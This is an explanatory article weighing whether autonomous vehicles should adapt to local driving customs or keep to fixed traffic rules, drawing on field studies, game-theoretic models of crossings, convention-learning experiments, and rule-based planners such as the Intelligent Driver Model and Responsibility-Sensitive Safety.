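# Should autonomous vehicles adapt to the implicit norms of other drivers or follow fixed rules? Arguments and evidence

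## Written rules, unwritten norms and the kinds of driving policy

In an autonomous vehicle (AV), software does all the driving, at least within set conditions such as a mapped part of one city. AVs already run as robotaxis on public streets in mixed traffic, alongside cars that people drive. Human drivers follow traffic law, but they also follow habits that appear in no statute and a few that statutes forbid. Engineers, traffic psychologists, lawyers and regulators disagree about how far an AV should adapt to these habits and how far it should keep to rules fixed in advance.

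When two cars on crossing roads enter an intersection with no lights or signs "at approximately the same time", New York requires the driver on the left to yield, according to the New York State Senate's *Vehicle approaching or entering intersection*. A car already in the intersection goes first, whichever side it came from. California's version, in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21800*, adds an exception for a road that ends at the junction, where drivers yield to traffic on the road that continues. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells learners that whoever reaches the intersection first has the right of way (the priority that law or custom gives one road user over another), and that the car on the right goes first only if there is a tie. The department also warns drivers never to assume that others will yield, and advises them to give up their own right of way when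 that helps prevent a collision.

Drivers often decide who goes first without following the written rule. *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, by De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues, describes two intersections in the Belgian province of Limburg that an observer watched for 30 hours each in late 2011. One had no signs, so drivers had to give priority to traffic from the right, the Belgian default. They broke that rule in 54 of 201 encounters, or 27%. The other had yield signs, and drivers broke the priority rule there in 8% of encounters.

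At the unsigned crossing, drivers treated the busier road as a main road, although the law ranked the two roads equally and they were equally wide. The busier road carried about nine times as much traffic as the other. Judging from the study's counts, drivers on the busy road took priority they did not have in 46 of 115 encounters, compared with 8 of 86 for drivers on the quiet road. Arriving first also made a breach more likely. De Ceunynck and colleagues read this as partly "first come, first served", though they allow that early arrivals may simply have misjudged the other car's speed. (California's handbook teaches that the driver who arrives first goes first.) In their statistical model, the odds of a breach were more than eight times higher when the car with priority stopped completely than when it only slowed. Stopping may not have caused those breaches, since some drivers will have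 stopped because the other car was plainly not going to. The study also covered only two crossings in dry daylight, which is weak support for general claims.

An AV's designers need to define "approximately" as a number for such a crossing. They also need to decide what the AV does when it has priority but the other car is not slowing, and what it does when it must yield to a car that has stopped and seems to be waiting.

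### Formal rules and informal norms

A formal rule is a requirement of traffic law, such as a speed limit or a full stop at a stop sign. An informal norm is an unwritten pattern of driving that people in a place follow and expect of others, whether or not it is legal. Björklund and Åberg (2005), in *Driver behaviour in intersections*, treat drivers as using an informal rule when behaviour that supplements or contradicts the formal rules becomes common at a particular intersection.

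In a survey, 1,276 Swedish drivers reported how often they would yield at ten hypothetical crossings. They were told each time that neither road was a major road, so the right-hand rule always applied. The direction the other car came from mattered a good deal to their answers, but so did the width of the roads and what the other driver was doing, which are irrelevant to the formal rule. The drivers fell into four groups: those who rarely yielded, those who always yielded, those who mostly followed the right-hand rule, and those whose answers changed from crossing to crossing. These are self-reports, but the Belgian observations point the same way.

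A common behaviour is a norm only if people also expect it of each other. The focus groups in *Sharing social space with strangers*, a study of driving etiquette, described courtesy as something drivers owe each other. They also talked about the wave that acknowledges it and how they react when someone leaves it out. Tailgating is common but is not a norm in this sense, because few drivers would feel wronged by someone who kept a proper distance.

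Some driving norms are local, and some have names. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge*, a 2017 Associated Press report, describes several norms. In the "California stop", drivers in Los Angeles and elsewhere roll through a stop sign if nothing is crossing. In the "Pittsburgh left", drivers going straight let one oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. Near Ann Arbor, Michigan, rush-hour drivers cross a double yellow line to queue for a left turn onto a freeway. Almost everywhere in the United States, people drive 10 to 15 miles per hour over the limit when the traffic around them does.

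Sorting such norms by their relation to the law helps in designing an AV, because some conflict with the law much more sharply than others.

**Norms that fill gaps in the law.** Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1142*, a driver who has stopped at a stop sign must then yield to any vehicle close enough to be "an immediate hazard". The legislature left drivers to judge how close that is. Traffic researchers study this judgment as gap acceptance, the choice to enter a space between vehicles, and measure it by the smallest gap a driver takes. In *An invariant may drive the decision to encroach at unsignalized intersections*, Smith, Thome and colleagues found that turning drivers left nearly identical margins from one situation to the next at any one intersection, though the researchers had expected wide variation. The margins differed between intersections, so drivers seem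 to carry a tacit standard for each place. An instruction to "follow the rules" doesn't specify what gap an AV should accept, so somebody has to choose a minimum, and the local standard is one obvious candidate.

**Norms that waive a legal priority.** A driver who lets an oncoming car make a Pittsburgh left gives up their own right of way. An AV can do the same without breaking any rule. According to Claims Journal, engineers had Carnegie Mellon University's cars wait at least a second at a green light for the intersection to clear. But Pennsylvania law requires left-turning drivers to yield to oncoming traffic, so one who turns without waiting for the courtesy commits a violation. Whether an encounter counts as a waiver or a breach can depend on who moved first, and the Belgian tally of 54 violations probably includes some of each, given how often drivers on the quiet road came to a complete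 stop. The custom is now a practical matter for at least one robotaxi company. WPXI's *Waymo's autonomous vehicles now making their way around Pittsburgh* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was testing its cars in the city with a safety driver behind the wheel and did not yet have state permission to remove that person.

Rolling stops, speeding with the flow and the Ann Arbor queue are **norms that break the law** under any reading of the statute. This is the only group in which an AV has to choose outright between the local custom and the formal rule.

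### Three questions about a driving policy

People debating "adaptive" and "rule-following" cars tend to conflate whether a car responds to other drivers, whether it obeys the law, and whether its choices come from hand-written instructions or from training. These can vary independently.

*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contingent from non-contingent driving policies. A contingent policy chooses whether to go or yield based on what the other road user has just done, such as slowing, stopping or holding speed. A non-contingent policy makes the same choice whatever the other does, as long as the layout of the crossing and the legal position are the same. The paper also separates contingent driving, which responds to a particular person's actions, from driving that is merely socially aware, such as slowing down where there are many pedestrians.

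They built three cars for a virtual-reality driving simulator. Each first matched the human driver's speed, so that the two would reach the crossing together. After that they differed:

- The contingent car consulted a neural network trained on recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers. As long as the network judged crossing inappropriate, the car kept slowing and kept checking.
- The always-yield car braked, crept at a slow constant speed to the edge of the intersection and then drove through.
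- The never-yield car drove on.

All three used the same standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, to control their speed in traffic. Even the non-contingent cars therefore adjusted their speed to other vehicles, but their decision about who goes first did not respond to those vehicles.

Legality is a separate matter. The never-yield car ran the same software whichever side it came from, but its legal position changed. It approached some participants from their right, where the right-hand rule gave it priority, and others from their left, where the rule required it to yield.

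Driving policies also differ in where their behaviour comes from. A rule-based planner chooses the vehicle's path using explicit, hand-written rules and constraints, while a learned planner gets its driving behaviour from training on data or in simulation. A rule-based planner need not be rigid, because a hand-written rule can refer to what others do. For example, applying the California handbook's rule of first arrival requires watching the other car. The table gives an example of each combination; entries that name no team are illustrations.

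| Policy | Hand-written | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent, lawful | Carnegie Mellon's cars hold back at a green light until the intersection clears | The contingent car of Yang and colleagues, when it waits for a driver on its right |
| Contingent, unlawful | Code for rolling through a stop sign at walking pace if the sensors find no cross traffic | A network that has copied rolling stops from human drivers, and rolls only when nobody is crossing |
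| Non-contingent, lawful | The always-yield car of Yang and colleagues, since giving way breaks no priority rule | A network that has learned to wait for every car in sight, even one that has stopped to let it go |
| Non-contingent, unlawful | The never-yield car of Yang and colleagues, when the human comes from its right | A network that has learned to treat the busier road as a main road and never checks for cars from the right |

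Yang and colleagues compare their contingent car with "rigid rules", but neither of the alternatives they built follows the rules of the road. One always yields and the other always goes first, regardless of who has priority. A preference for the contingent car over these two therefore doesn't show that drivers would prefer it to a car that watches others closely and also keeps to the right-hand rule.

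### The case for each side in brief

Karl Iagnemma, then chief executive of the self-driving software company NuTonomy, argued for adapting. "Humans violate the rules in a safe and principled way," he said in Transport Topics' 2017 report *It's No Use Honking. The Robot at the Wheel Can't Hear You*, and AVs may have to do the same to avoid becoming bottlenecks. In his view, a car that drives very differently from everyone around it will cause frustration at best and accidents at worst. Yang and colleagues hold a milder view that does not require AVs to break the law. They argue that an AV should learn how local drivers respond to others, so that its driving is familiar as well as contingent on what others do.

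The weak point in Iagnemma's version is the word "principled". Drivers commonly roll through stop signs, but that does not show that they do it with care, and a developer who wants to copy only the careful violations has to specify which ones they are. Kyle Vogt, who then ran the robotaxi company Cruise, described its cars in the same report as built to "emulate human driving behavior but with the human mistakes omitted". A developer with that aim would still have to decide whether a rolling stop is a behaviour to emulate or a mistake to omit.

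Some jurisdictions, including Nevada and Ontario, require AVs to comply with the existing rules of the road. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) argues for setting a robotaxi's behavior in advance. A robotaxi can be safer than a human on average and still do something dangerous when a police officer waves it through a red light or an ambulance needs it to move. He wants manufacturers to identify situations in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road conditions, and to show regulators beforehand what the car will do in each, including when its confidence drops. Regulators would not need to see every line of code to check this.

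Tsipursky wants the car to follow a fixed procedure, which can still include responding to people, as when a car obeys an officer's hand signal. This is compatible with much of what supporters of adaptation want. The engineers of the Carnegie Mellon cars, for example, wrote the response to the Pittsburgh left in advance, and anyone could test it. The two sides disagree about norms that involve breaking the law and about learned planners whose responses nobody can list beforehand.

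### Two senses of predictability

Both camps say they want AVs to be predictable. Supporters of fixed rules mean that a car should follow the rules, so that anyone who knows them can work out its next move, while supporters of adaptation mean that it should do what the people around it expect. *Interaction in traffic*, by the Finnish road safety organisation Liikenneturva, describes traffic as based on both regulations and mutual anticipation, and identifies surprise as what irritates drivers most.

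The two senses coincide where most people follow the formal rule, as at the Belgian yield signs, but they differed at the unsigned crossing. An AV on the quiet road that drove out to take its legal priority would have surprised many of the drivers approaching it. De Ceunynck and colleagues point to the danger when one driver applies the formal rule and the other the informal one.

Matching other drivers' expectations is not necessarily safer, because expectations differ from driver to driver. Some people are wrong about who has the right of way, and visitors may know only the written rule. Sociologists cited by Yang and colleagues use the term "social accidents" for crashes between people from different groups who read the same situation differently. Björklund and Åberg found four yielding strategies within one country, so to do what the other driver expects, an AV must first work out which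 kind of driver it has met, in the second or two before both cars reach the crossing. Expectations can also shift as people get used to AVs, and the AVs' own behavior changes too. Waymo, for example, changed how its cars made turns because they were cutting corners closer than people do.

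## What coordination theory says about fixed and adaptive drivers

At a crossing, each driver's best choice depends on what the other will do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, and even a very small model gives a fair idea of what each driver gains and loses when one of them follows a fixed policy.

### The crossing as a game of chicken

Two cars reach an unsigned crossing together, and each driver either goes or waits. Suppose, for illustration, that if one goes and the other waits, the driver who goes gets 10 points and the one who waits gets 0. If both wait, they are stuck and each loses 2 points. If both go, they crash and each loses 100. The table lists driver A's points first, then driver B's.

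| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | −2, −2 | 0, 10 |
| **A goes** | 10, 0 | −100, −100 |

The game resembles chicken, in which two people drive straight at each other and whoever swerves loses. In textbook chicken, though, a driver who swerves does better if the other driver swerves too. At a crossing, each driver wants to go first, but a driver who waits would rather the other car go than have both wait.

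Let *q* be the chance that the other driver waits. Going is worth 10*q* − 100(1 − *q*) on average, and waiting is worth −2*q*. Going is better when 112*q* is more than 100, that is, when the other driver waits more than about 89% of the time. This threshold rises to almost 99% if the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points instead of 100, and falls to 62.5% if the penalty is 20.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. This game has three. In two, one driver goes and the other waits. In the third, each driver chooses at random, waiting with a probability of 100/112. Both cars then wait in about 80% of encounters, one goes in about 19%, and they crash in just over 1%. Each driver averages about −1.8 points, hardly better than the −2 they would get if everyone always waited.

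Drivers do much better if they both see and act on something that tells them apart, such as which car is on the right. If the car on the right always goes, there are no crashes or stand-offs, and a driver who is on the right half the time averages 5 points. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because the players tie their choices to a common signal and none gains by ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives traffic lights as an example.

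People who play such a game for points behave roughly this way. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a simulated car and another a simulated pedestrian. (This is a different team from the one that built the three simulator cars.) Players received a bonus for crossing first, a small penalty for each change of speed and a large penalty for a collision. The best joint scores came when one player held a steady speed and let the other accelerate through. Players who started with an advantage in position or speed tended to go first. When neither had an advantage, the car went first more often, perhaps because the pedestrian's penalty for a collision was larger.

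### A car that always yields

Now suppose one of the cars is an AV that always waits, and the human driver knows it. The human goes every time and collects 10 points, while the AV's passengers get 0. Under a fair convention, each would average 5. The total is 10 points either way and nobody crashes, so the policy wastes nothing in a single encounter, but it makes the AV's passengers do all the waiting.

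Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied this reasoning to people on foot, in a game he calls "crosswalk chicken". In his own summary of the argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he writes that pedestrians today usually wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. An AV is neither drunk nor distracted, and it follows the law, so a pedestrian can step out with impunity, and a cyclist can take the middle of the lane, as long as the AV has room to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in his model yielded to a human driver but crossed in front of an AV.

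As a result, Millard-Ball expects AVs to be slow in dense city centres and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. He also doubts that AVs would drive considerately around each other, since each could cut in and rely on the other to brake. Planners could respond with fences, fewer crosswalks and more enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give the streets to pedestrians and keep drop-offs at the edge of the centre.

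Pedestrians who step onto a crosswalk in front of an AV, but would not have dared to in front of a human driver, are often taking priority that the law already gives them, so part of what he describes is not exploitation. The complaint is stronger against people who cross where they have no priority because they can do that just as safely.

An always-yielding car may still be the safest choice. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a cyclist who meets either an AV or a human driver. The AV's penalty for hitting the cyclist is so large that stopping is its best choice whatever the cyclist does, so the cyclist rides on. With a human driver, both sides choose at random in equilibrium, with the cyclist yielding about 94% of the time and the driver stopping about 97% of the time. In the simulations, collisions became rarer as the share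 of AVs rose. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that AVs always stop, and the model leaves out cars that fail to see the cyclist.

Waiting for one pedestrian delays a car's passengers by a few seconds, but on a busy street these delays add up as more pedestrians arrive. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) describe the extreme case as the "Freezing Robot Problem", in which a machine that stops for everyone makes no progress. Two AVs that always yield also need another rule to decide which goes first when they meet at a crossing.

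Millard-Ball's argument depends on people being able to tell which cars are AVs. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that he acknowledges this, and that a slow rollout could leave pedestrians unsure whether a car has a human driver. In the crossing game, if AVs look like other cars, a driver without priority gains by pushing in only when AVs make up more than 89% of encounters, but if AVs are recognisable, the driver gains by pushing in front of them however rare they are. Drivers may already be making the distinction on highways. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that they cut in closer in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human drivers.

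### Commitment and credible threats

By contrast, if a driver knows that the other car will never yield, their best response is to wait, and the other car gets 10 points every time. Millard-Ball writes that a good way to win at chicken is to "behave as a sociopath", and that AVs cannot do this.

The advantage lasts only while other drivers respond, and two committed cars would always crash if they met. Suppose a fraction *f* of drivers don't respond, because they are distracted, can't stop or are just as stubborn. The committed car then averages 10 − 110*f* points. This beats the fair convention as long as *f* is below about 4.5%, so the car still gains if one driver in a hundred fails to respond. But then one encounter in a hundred ends in a crash, and the two drivers together average 7.9 points instead of 10. A company that counted only its own passengers' time and its own crash costs could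 therefore prefer a policy that leaves everyone else worse off.

An AV with a contingent policy can still be exploited. Suppose it waits whenever the other car keeps coming and goes whenever the other car slows. Each response is the best one at that moment, but a human who knows the policy only has to keep coming and the AV will wait, just as an always-yielding car would. To keep some of its turns, the AV must sometimes refuse to yield even when yielding would be safer.

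Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled how much road users need to hold their ground. Their game, Sequential Chicken, divides each player's path into squares and time into turns. On every turn, both players simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). The model measures everything in seconds, so the penalty for a crash is the number of seconds a player would give up to avoid it. The model finds the equilibrium choice for each pair of positions by working backwards from the possible endings.

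In the solution, each player is unlikely to slow down when far from the meeting point, but the chance of slowing rises towards one half per turn as they get closer. As soon as one slows and the other does not, the order is settled and both go fast. The chance that neither ever slows can be tiny but is never zero, and this risk keeps the other player from pushing in every time.

An engineer can hardly propose a car that deliberately runs a small risk of hitting someone. Soni and Fox suggest that milder but more frequent penalties could deter pedestrians from pushing in just as well. For example, the vehicle could edge uncomfortably close to a person who pushes in, without touching them. This is more palatable than a threat of collision, but the vehicle must control its distance very well, and pedestrians may reasonably object to software that intimidates them.

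### Two conventions at one crossing

A convention helps only if both drivers follow it. Suppose an AV applies "yield to the right" while the human applies "first to arrive goes". When one car arrives well ahead of the other, it has gone before a conflict can arise. In near-ties there are four possibilities, since either car can be on the right and either can arrive slightly earlier.

| Slightly earlier | On the right | AV | Human | Result |
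|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | AV | Goes | Waits | AV first |
| Human | Human | Waits | Goes | Human first |
| Human | AV | Goes | Goes | Both go |
| AV | Human | Waits | Waits | Stand-off |

Both drivers are following a sensible rule in every row. If the four cases are equally common and neither driver reacts to the other, each averages −23 points, far worse than the −1.8 from choosing at random in equilibrium. Drivers who each trust a different convention go half the time, whereas those who choose at random go only about 11% of the time, because they know they may be wrong.

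The harm from mismatched conventions depends on the stakes. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, work with a milder game of chicken. Players average 2 points when they use the same cue, 1.5 when they use unrelated cues, and 1 when they read the same cue in opposite ways. Players with no convention also average 1.5. A mismatch does more harm at a crossing because a crash is much worse than a lost turn.

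A real driver who sees the other car still moving will usually brake, so a mismatch should cause hard braking and hesitation more often than a collision. This is a good reason for an AV to watch what the other driver does, even if it has a fixed rule about priority. It can stop when the human is evidently going and creep forward when the human is evidently waiting. But if the human makes the same correction at the same moment, both stop or both start again.

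Written law doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) describes simulator scenarios that use the same order of priority as California's handbook: the first car to arrive goes first, and the car on the right goes first only in a tie. Two drivers can both accept this rule and still disagree about whether a gap of half a second counts as a tie. An AV might measure the gap precisely, treat it as a tie and go because it is on the right, while the human driver is sure they arrived first.

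### How conventions start and why they last

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and wants to conform as long as the others do. A different regularity would also have worked. Nobody needs to have agreed to the convention or to enforce it. Where everyone else drives on the right, for example, the risk of a collision gives each driver a reason to do the same.

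Expectations therefore hold a convention in place even when few people would choose it if they were starting over. The economist Robert Sugden adds that a convention must be able to resist newcomers who try to establish a different one. Lewis also expected conventions to turn into norms, because people reproach those who break them.

A place's convention is partly an accident. Herrmann and Skyrms repeat another theorist's example of a society that gives priority to the person with the longer thumb. That rule would prevent fights just as well as respect for ownership does. At the unsigned Belgian crossing, the law gave priority to the car on the right, but many drivers gave it to the car on the busier road.

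A convention does not always appear. Herrmann and Skyrms simulated populations that began with one individual who was always aggressive and one who was always passive. Newcomers occasionally invented conditional strategies, such as being aggressive only towards opponents with a smaller value of some trait. A single conditional strategy made up more than three quarters of the population in 5.6% of runs after 100 rounds, and in 26.2% after 600. The earliest invention had an advantage, but a later one won in about 41% of takeovers. These agents reproduced in proportion to their points and never reasoned about each other, so the speeds are weak evidence of how quickly conventions would form on roads. The finding that the outcome depends on history is more general.

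### What a fleet could do to a local norm

Unlike human drivers, who each have their own habits, thousands of AVs can run the same software. Judging by the crossing game, such a fleet could change a local convention while it is still quite small.

Take a near-tie in which the car on the left arrives slightly first. Local drivers follow first arrival, so that car goes and the car on the right waits. Now add AVs that look like any other car and rigidly apply right-hand priority:

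1. A human on the left sometimes meets an AV from the right that does not wait. Going is worthwhile only if the other car waits more than 89% of the time. Once AVs account for more than about 11% of encounters, the human does better to wait.
2. Humans on the right then find that every car on their left is waiting, whether a person or software is driving, and they start to go.

The custom has changed from first arrival to right-hand priority, although eight of every nine encounters still involve humans. If a driver loses 1,000 points in a crash, the tipping point is only about 1.2%, because people who fear a crash more give way to a smaller minority.

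Once an unrecognised fleet that never yields passes the same 11%, waiting becomes the best choice for every human driver in every encounter. Human drivers then wait for each other too, so the old convention collapses and no new one replaces it. An unrecognised fleet that always yields does not disrupt the convention until it reaches 89%. A fleet that adopts the local custom makes that custom safer for everyone else to follow, which strengthens harmful customs as well as useful ones.

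The 11% figure is probably too low for real streets. It requires AVs that go even when a human on the left is already moving, and no responsible developer would build them. If the AV brakes instead, the human who goes first still gets through and has no reason to change. The calculation also assumes that people know how often they meet AVs and respond only to points. If they can recognise AVs, they may keep one convention for each other and another for robotaxis. Scientific American uses Millard-Ball's argument to reach a different conclusion, that local crossing customs would stop mattering because cars would yield to pedestrians at every corner.

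The transition, when human-driven and automated vehicles share the road, may be the hardest period. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations, still in development, in which inconsistencies between the two kinds of vehicles could increase the number of crashes during this period.

### Software that learns a convention

If a convention is partly an accident of history, nobody can work it out from just the layout of the road and the wish to avoid crashes. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) demonstrated this with ten simulated agents on a grid of roads. Each agent earned a point for reaching a goal and lost five for hitting another agent. The agents learned by practising with each other, a method called self-play. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on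 the right. An agent did well in its own group but badly when moved into a group with the opposite habit.

The remedy was to show the agent a little of the group's behaviour during training. The researchers kept the reward for driving well and added a second term that rewarded matching the observed actions:

training objective = driving reward + λ × (log-probability of the observed actions)

The weight λ sets how much the observations count. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to get the learner to drive on the right side of the road. Imitating those 20 observations without self-play did not produce a competent driver. The learner worked out how to drive through self-play and used the observations to identify which of the workable conventions was in force.

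They also tried a game in which two agents can each forage safely or hunt together for a larger reward. An agent that hunts alone gets nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, but they often did when they were also given a moderate number of observations of a partner that hunted. Some driving customs have a similar structure. A driver who makes a Pittsburgh left relies on the oncoming car to hold back, and software that practised only with cautious copies of itself might never learn the custom.

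The method assumes that a stable convention already exists and that nobody gains by departing from it. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave conflicts of interest to future work, so the method suits choosing a side of the road better than competing over who goes first. Learning stops before the agent joins the group, so an AV trained this way would be adapted to local conventions but might not respond to the particular driver in front of it.

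Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, tested whether simulated drivers would invent road rules without being shown any. The agents were rewarded for reaching a destination and penalised for crashing or leaving the road, with smaller incentives for speed and smooth driving. At a simulated intersection copied from a real one, the agent that arrived first also left first about 85% of the time. In other experiments, agents kept to lanes and obeyed traffic signals without being told what the signal's states meant. The researchers had to infer from the agents' behaviour which state they treated as green.

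Agents followed the signals more when the road was crowded and when their sensors were unreliable. An agent with a clear view could cross safely on red. This fits the crossing game, where a shared signal most helps drivers who cannot tell what the others will do. AV sensors may be better than human eyes, so software trained only for speed and safety may rely less on a rule that human drivers depend on.

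Conventions that emerge in simulation can differ from those human drivers follow, so an autonomous car still needs to observe real traffic. On a simulated one-way highway, the faster agents settled in the right-hand lane, whereas drivers in the United States expect faster traffic on the left. The simulated convention worked just as well, but a car that followed it on an American freeway would get in other drivers' way. All the agents also shared one neural network and trained to maximise their total reward, which should make conventions easier to form than among separate drivers with competing interests.

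### Unknown payoffs, repeated meetings and police

The crossing game assumes that each driver knows how the other values a crash and a delay. An experiment by Soni and Fox suggests how uncertain these values are. They had 27 people each walk 20 times across the path of a small automated vehicle running Sequential Chicken. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the participants had to take very small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the encounters where the two were on course to meet. Their yielding matched the model's predicted curve only if they treated a crash as being as bad as losing about 3 seconds. The researchers would have expected something like millions of seconds in real traffic.

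They suggest that people were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as a collision. The safety measures must also have mattered. Three crossings ended in emergency stops, and those participants said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without the safety measures. The fit therefore supports the model's account of how people concede, but the 3-second figure applies to a very slow vehicle that everyone knew would stop. An AV on a real street also has no table of the other person's costs, so it has to infer from their movement whether they are in a hurry, unaware of the car or just bold.

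Repeated encounters change the incentives. Two strangers who meet once at a crossing learn nothing useful for next time, but a robotaxi company's cars encounter the same city's pedestrians and drivers every day, and what a pedestrian learns from one car holds for all of them until the software changes. The company can therefore more easily establish that its cars insist on their turn, but people can also more easily discover if they don't. When the company decides how its cars should behave, it has to consider the effect on later encounters, which an engineer who tunes each encounter separately would miss.

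Police and fines also change the payoffs. Against an AV that always waits, a driver without priority gets 10 points by going and −2 by waiting. An expected penalty of more than 12 points would deter them, such as a 10% chance of a fine worth more than 120 points. AVs carry cameras that could raise the chance of being caught. With enough enforcement, a cautious AV could go when it has priority without threatening anybody, but enforcement would not resolve stand-offs in which two drivers each believe the other has priority.

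## What rule-based planners guarantee and where they stall

A driver in the crossing game only chooses between going and waiting, but a real AV has to choose a path and a speed, and reconsider both several times a second as traffic changes. If its planner is rule-based, engineers can check what it will do and sometimes prove it. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as a safe gap or a good enough reason to cross a painted line.

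### From sensor data to a path

Suppose an AV comes up behind a delivery van that blocks its lane. A typical system deals with the van in five steps:

1. It turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, such as the van, the lane markings and an oncoming car, with a position and speed for each.
2. It predicts where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. The simplest prediction is that everyone keeps their present speed and direction.
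3. It generates candidate paths, such as stopping behind the van, squeezing past inside the lane or swinging out over the line.
4. It rejects any path that breaks a hard constraint, such as one that comes too close to the oncoming car's predicted position.
5. It ranks the remaining paths by softer criteria such as comfort and progress, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes.

The car follows that path for a fraction of a second, then repeats the process with new data. Neural networks usually do the first step, even in a system with a rule-based planner. The second step, prediction, matters most to the dispute over adaptation. If the predictions ignore the AV's own actions, the planner can react to other drivers but cannot predict that one of them would slow down to let the AV in.

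### The Intelligent Driver Model

One of the simplest planners is a single formula for following the car ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the Intelligent Driver Model to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δ*v* at which it is closing that gap:

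acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

Here *v*₀ is the driver's desired speed, *a* is the maximum acceleration and *b* is a comfortable braking rate. The desired gap, *s*\*, consists of the space the driver leaves in standing traffic (*s*₀), a distance that grows with speed (based on *T*, the driver's preferred headway in seconds) and an allowance for closing in on a slower vehicle. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets vanishes and the car speeds up towards *v*₀. When the gap is too short, that term dominates and the car brakes.

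Suppose *v*₀ is 30 m/s, *s*₀ is 2 m, *T* is 1.5 s, *a* is 1 m/s² and *b* is 2 m/s². A car following another at a steady 20 m/s settles about 36 metres behind it. If a car at the same speed instead has a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead, it brakes at 2.2 m/s², slightly harder than it needs to. If the obstacle is 50 metres ahead, it brakes at 11 m/s², although 4 m/s² would be enough. Treiber and colleagues designed the model to brake harder than necessary in emergencies, which keeps simulated cars from colliding, but few real cars can brake that hard.

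The formula includes a social habit, because *T* describes how closely people like to follow, but it has no term for signs or priority. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside several learned planners that also had no explicit knowledge of traffic signs. Each planner both obeyed the sign and reached the destination in fewer than one scene in ten.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

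Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed the best-known attempt to prove that an AV drives safely. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form:

- Don't run into the car ahead.
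- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way when others fail to give it.
- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid a crash whenever that is possible without causing another.

Together these rules define a safety envelope, the minimum distances a vehicle must keep to avoid causing a crash under stated assumptions.

For the first rule, RSS assumes a bad but plausible case. The car ahead brakes hard. The follower takes a moment to respond, and may even be accelerating during that time, before it brakes too. The required gap is

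*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*f² / (2*b*f)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the follower and the leader are *v*ᵣ and *v*f, ρ is the response time, *a* is the most the follower might accelerate while responding, *b*ᵣ is the braking the follower will at least manage, and *b*f is the hardest braking it expects from the leader. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of up to 8 m/s² by the car ahead.

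| | Follower brakes at 4 m/s² | Follower brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while responding | 10.3 m | 10.3 m |
| Follower's braking distance | 55.1 m | 36.8 m |
| Leader's braking distance (subtracted) | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Required gap | about 40 m | 22 m |

Changing one assumption about braking shortens the headway from two seconds to 1.1, while the formula and the proof stay the same. At two seconds, an AV on a busy highway would leave enough room for other drivers to keep pulling in front of it, while at 1.1 it would drive much more like the people around it.

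The assumption about the car ahead matters as much. The cautious follower needs 65 metres if the designers allow for a leader that could stop instantly, but only 32 if they assume that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s². With the shorter distance, the guarantee fails when somebody does brake harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. A fixed rule about distance therefore depends on a judgement about normal driving.

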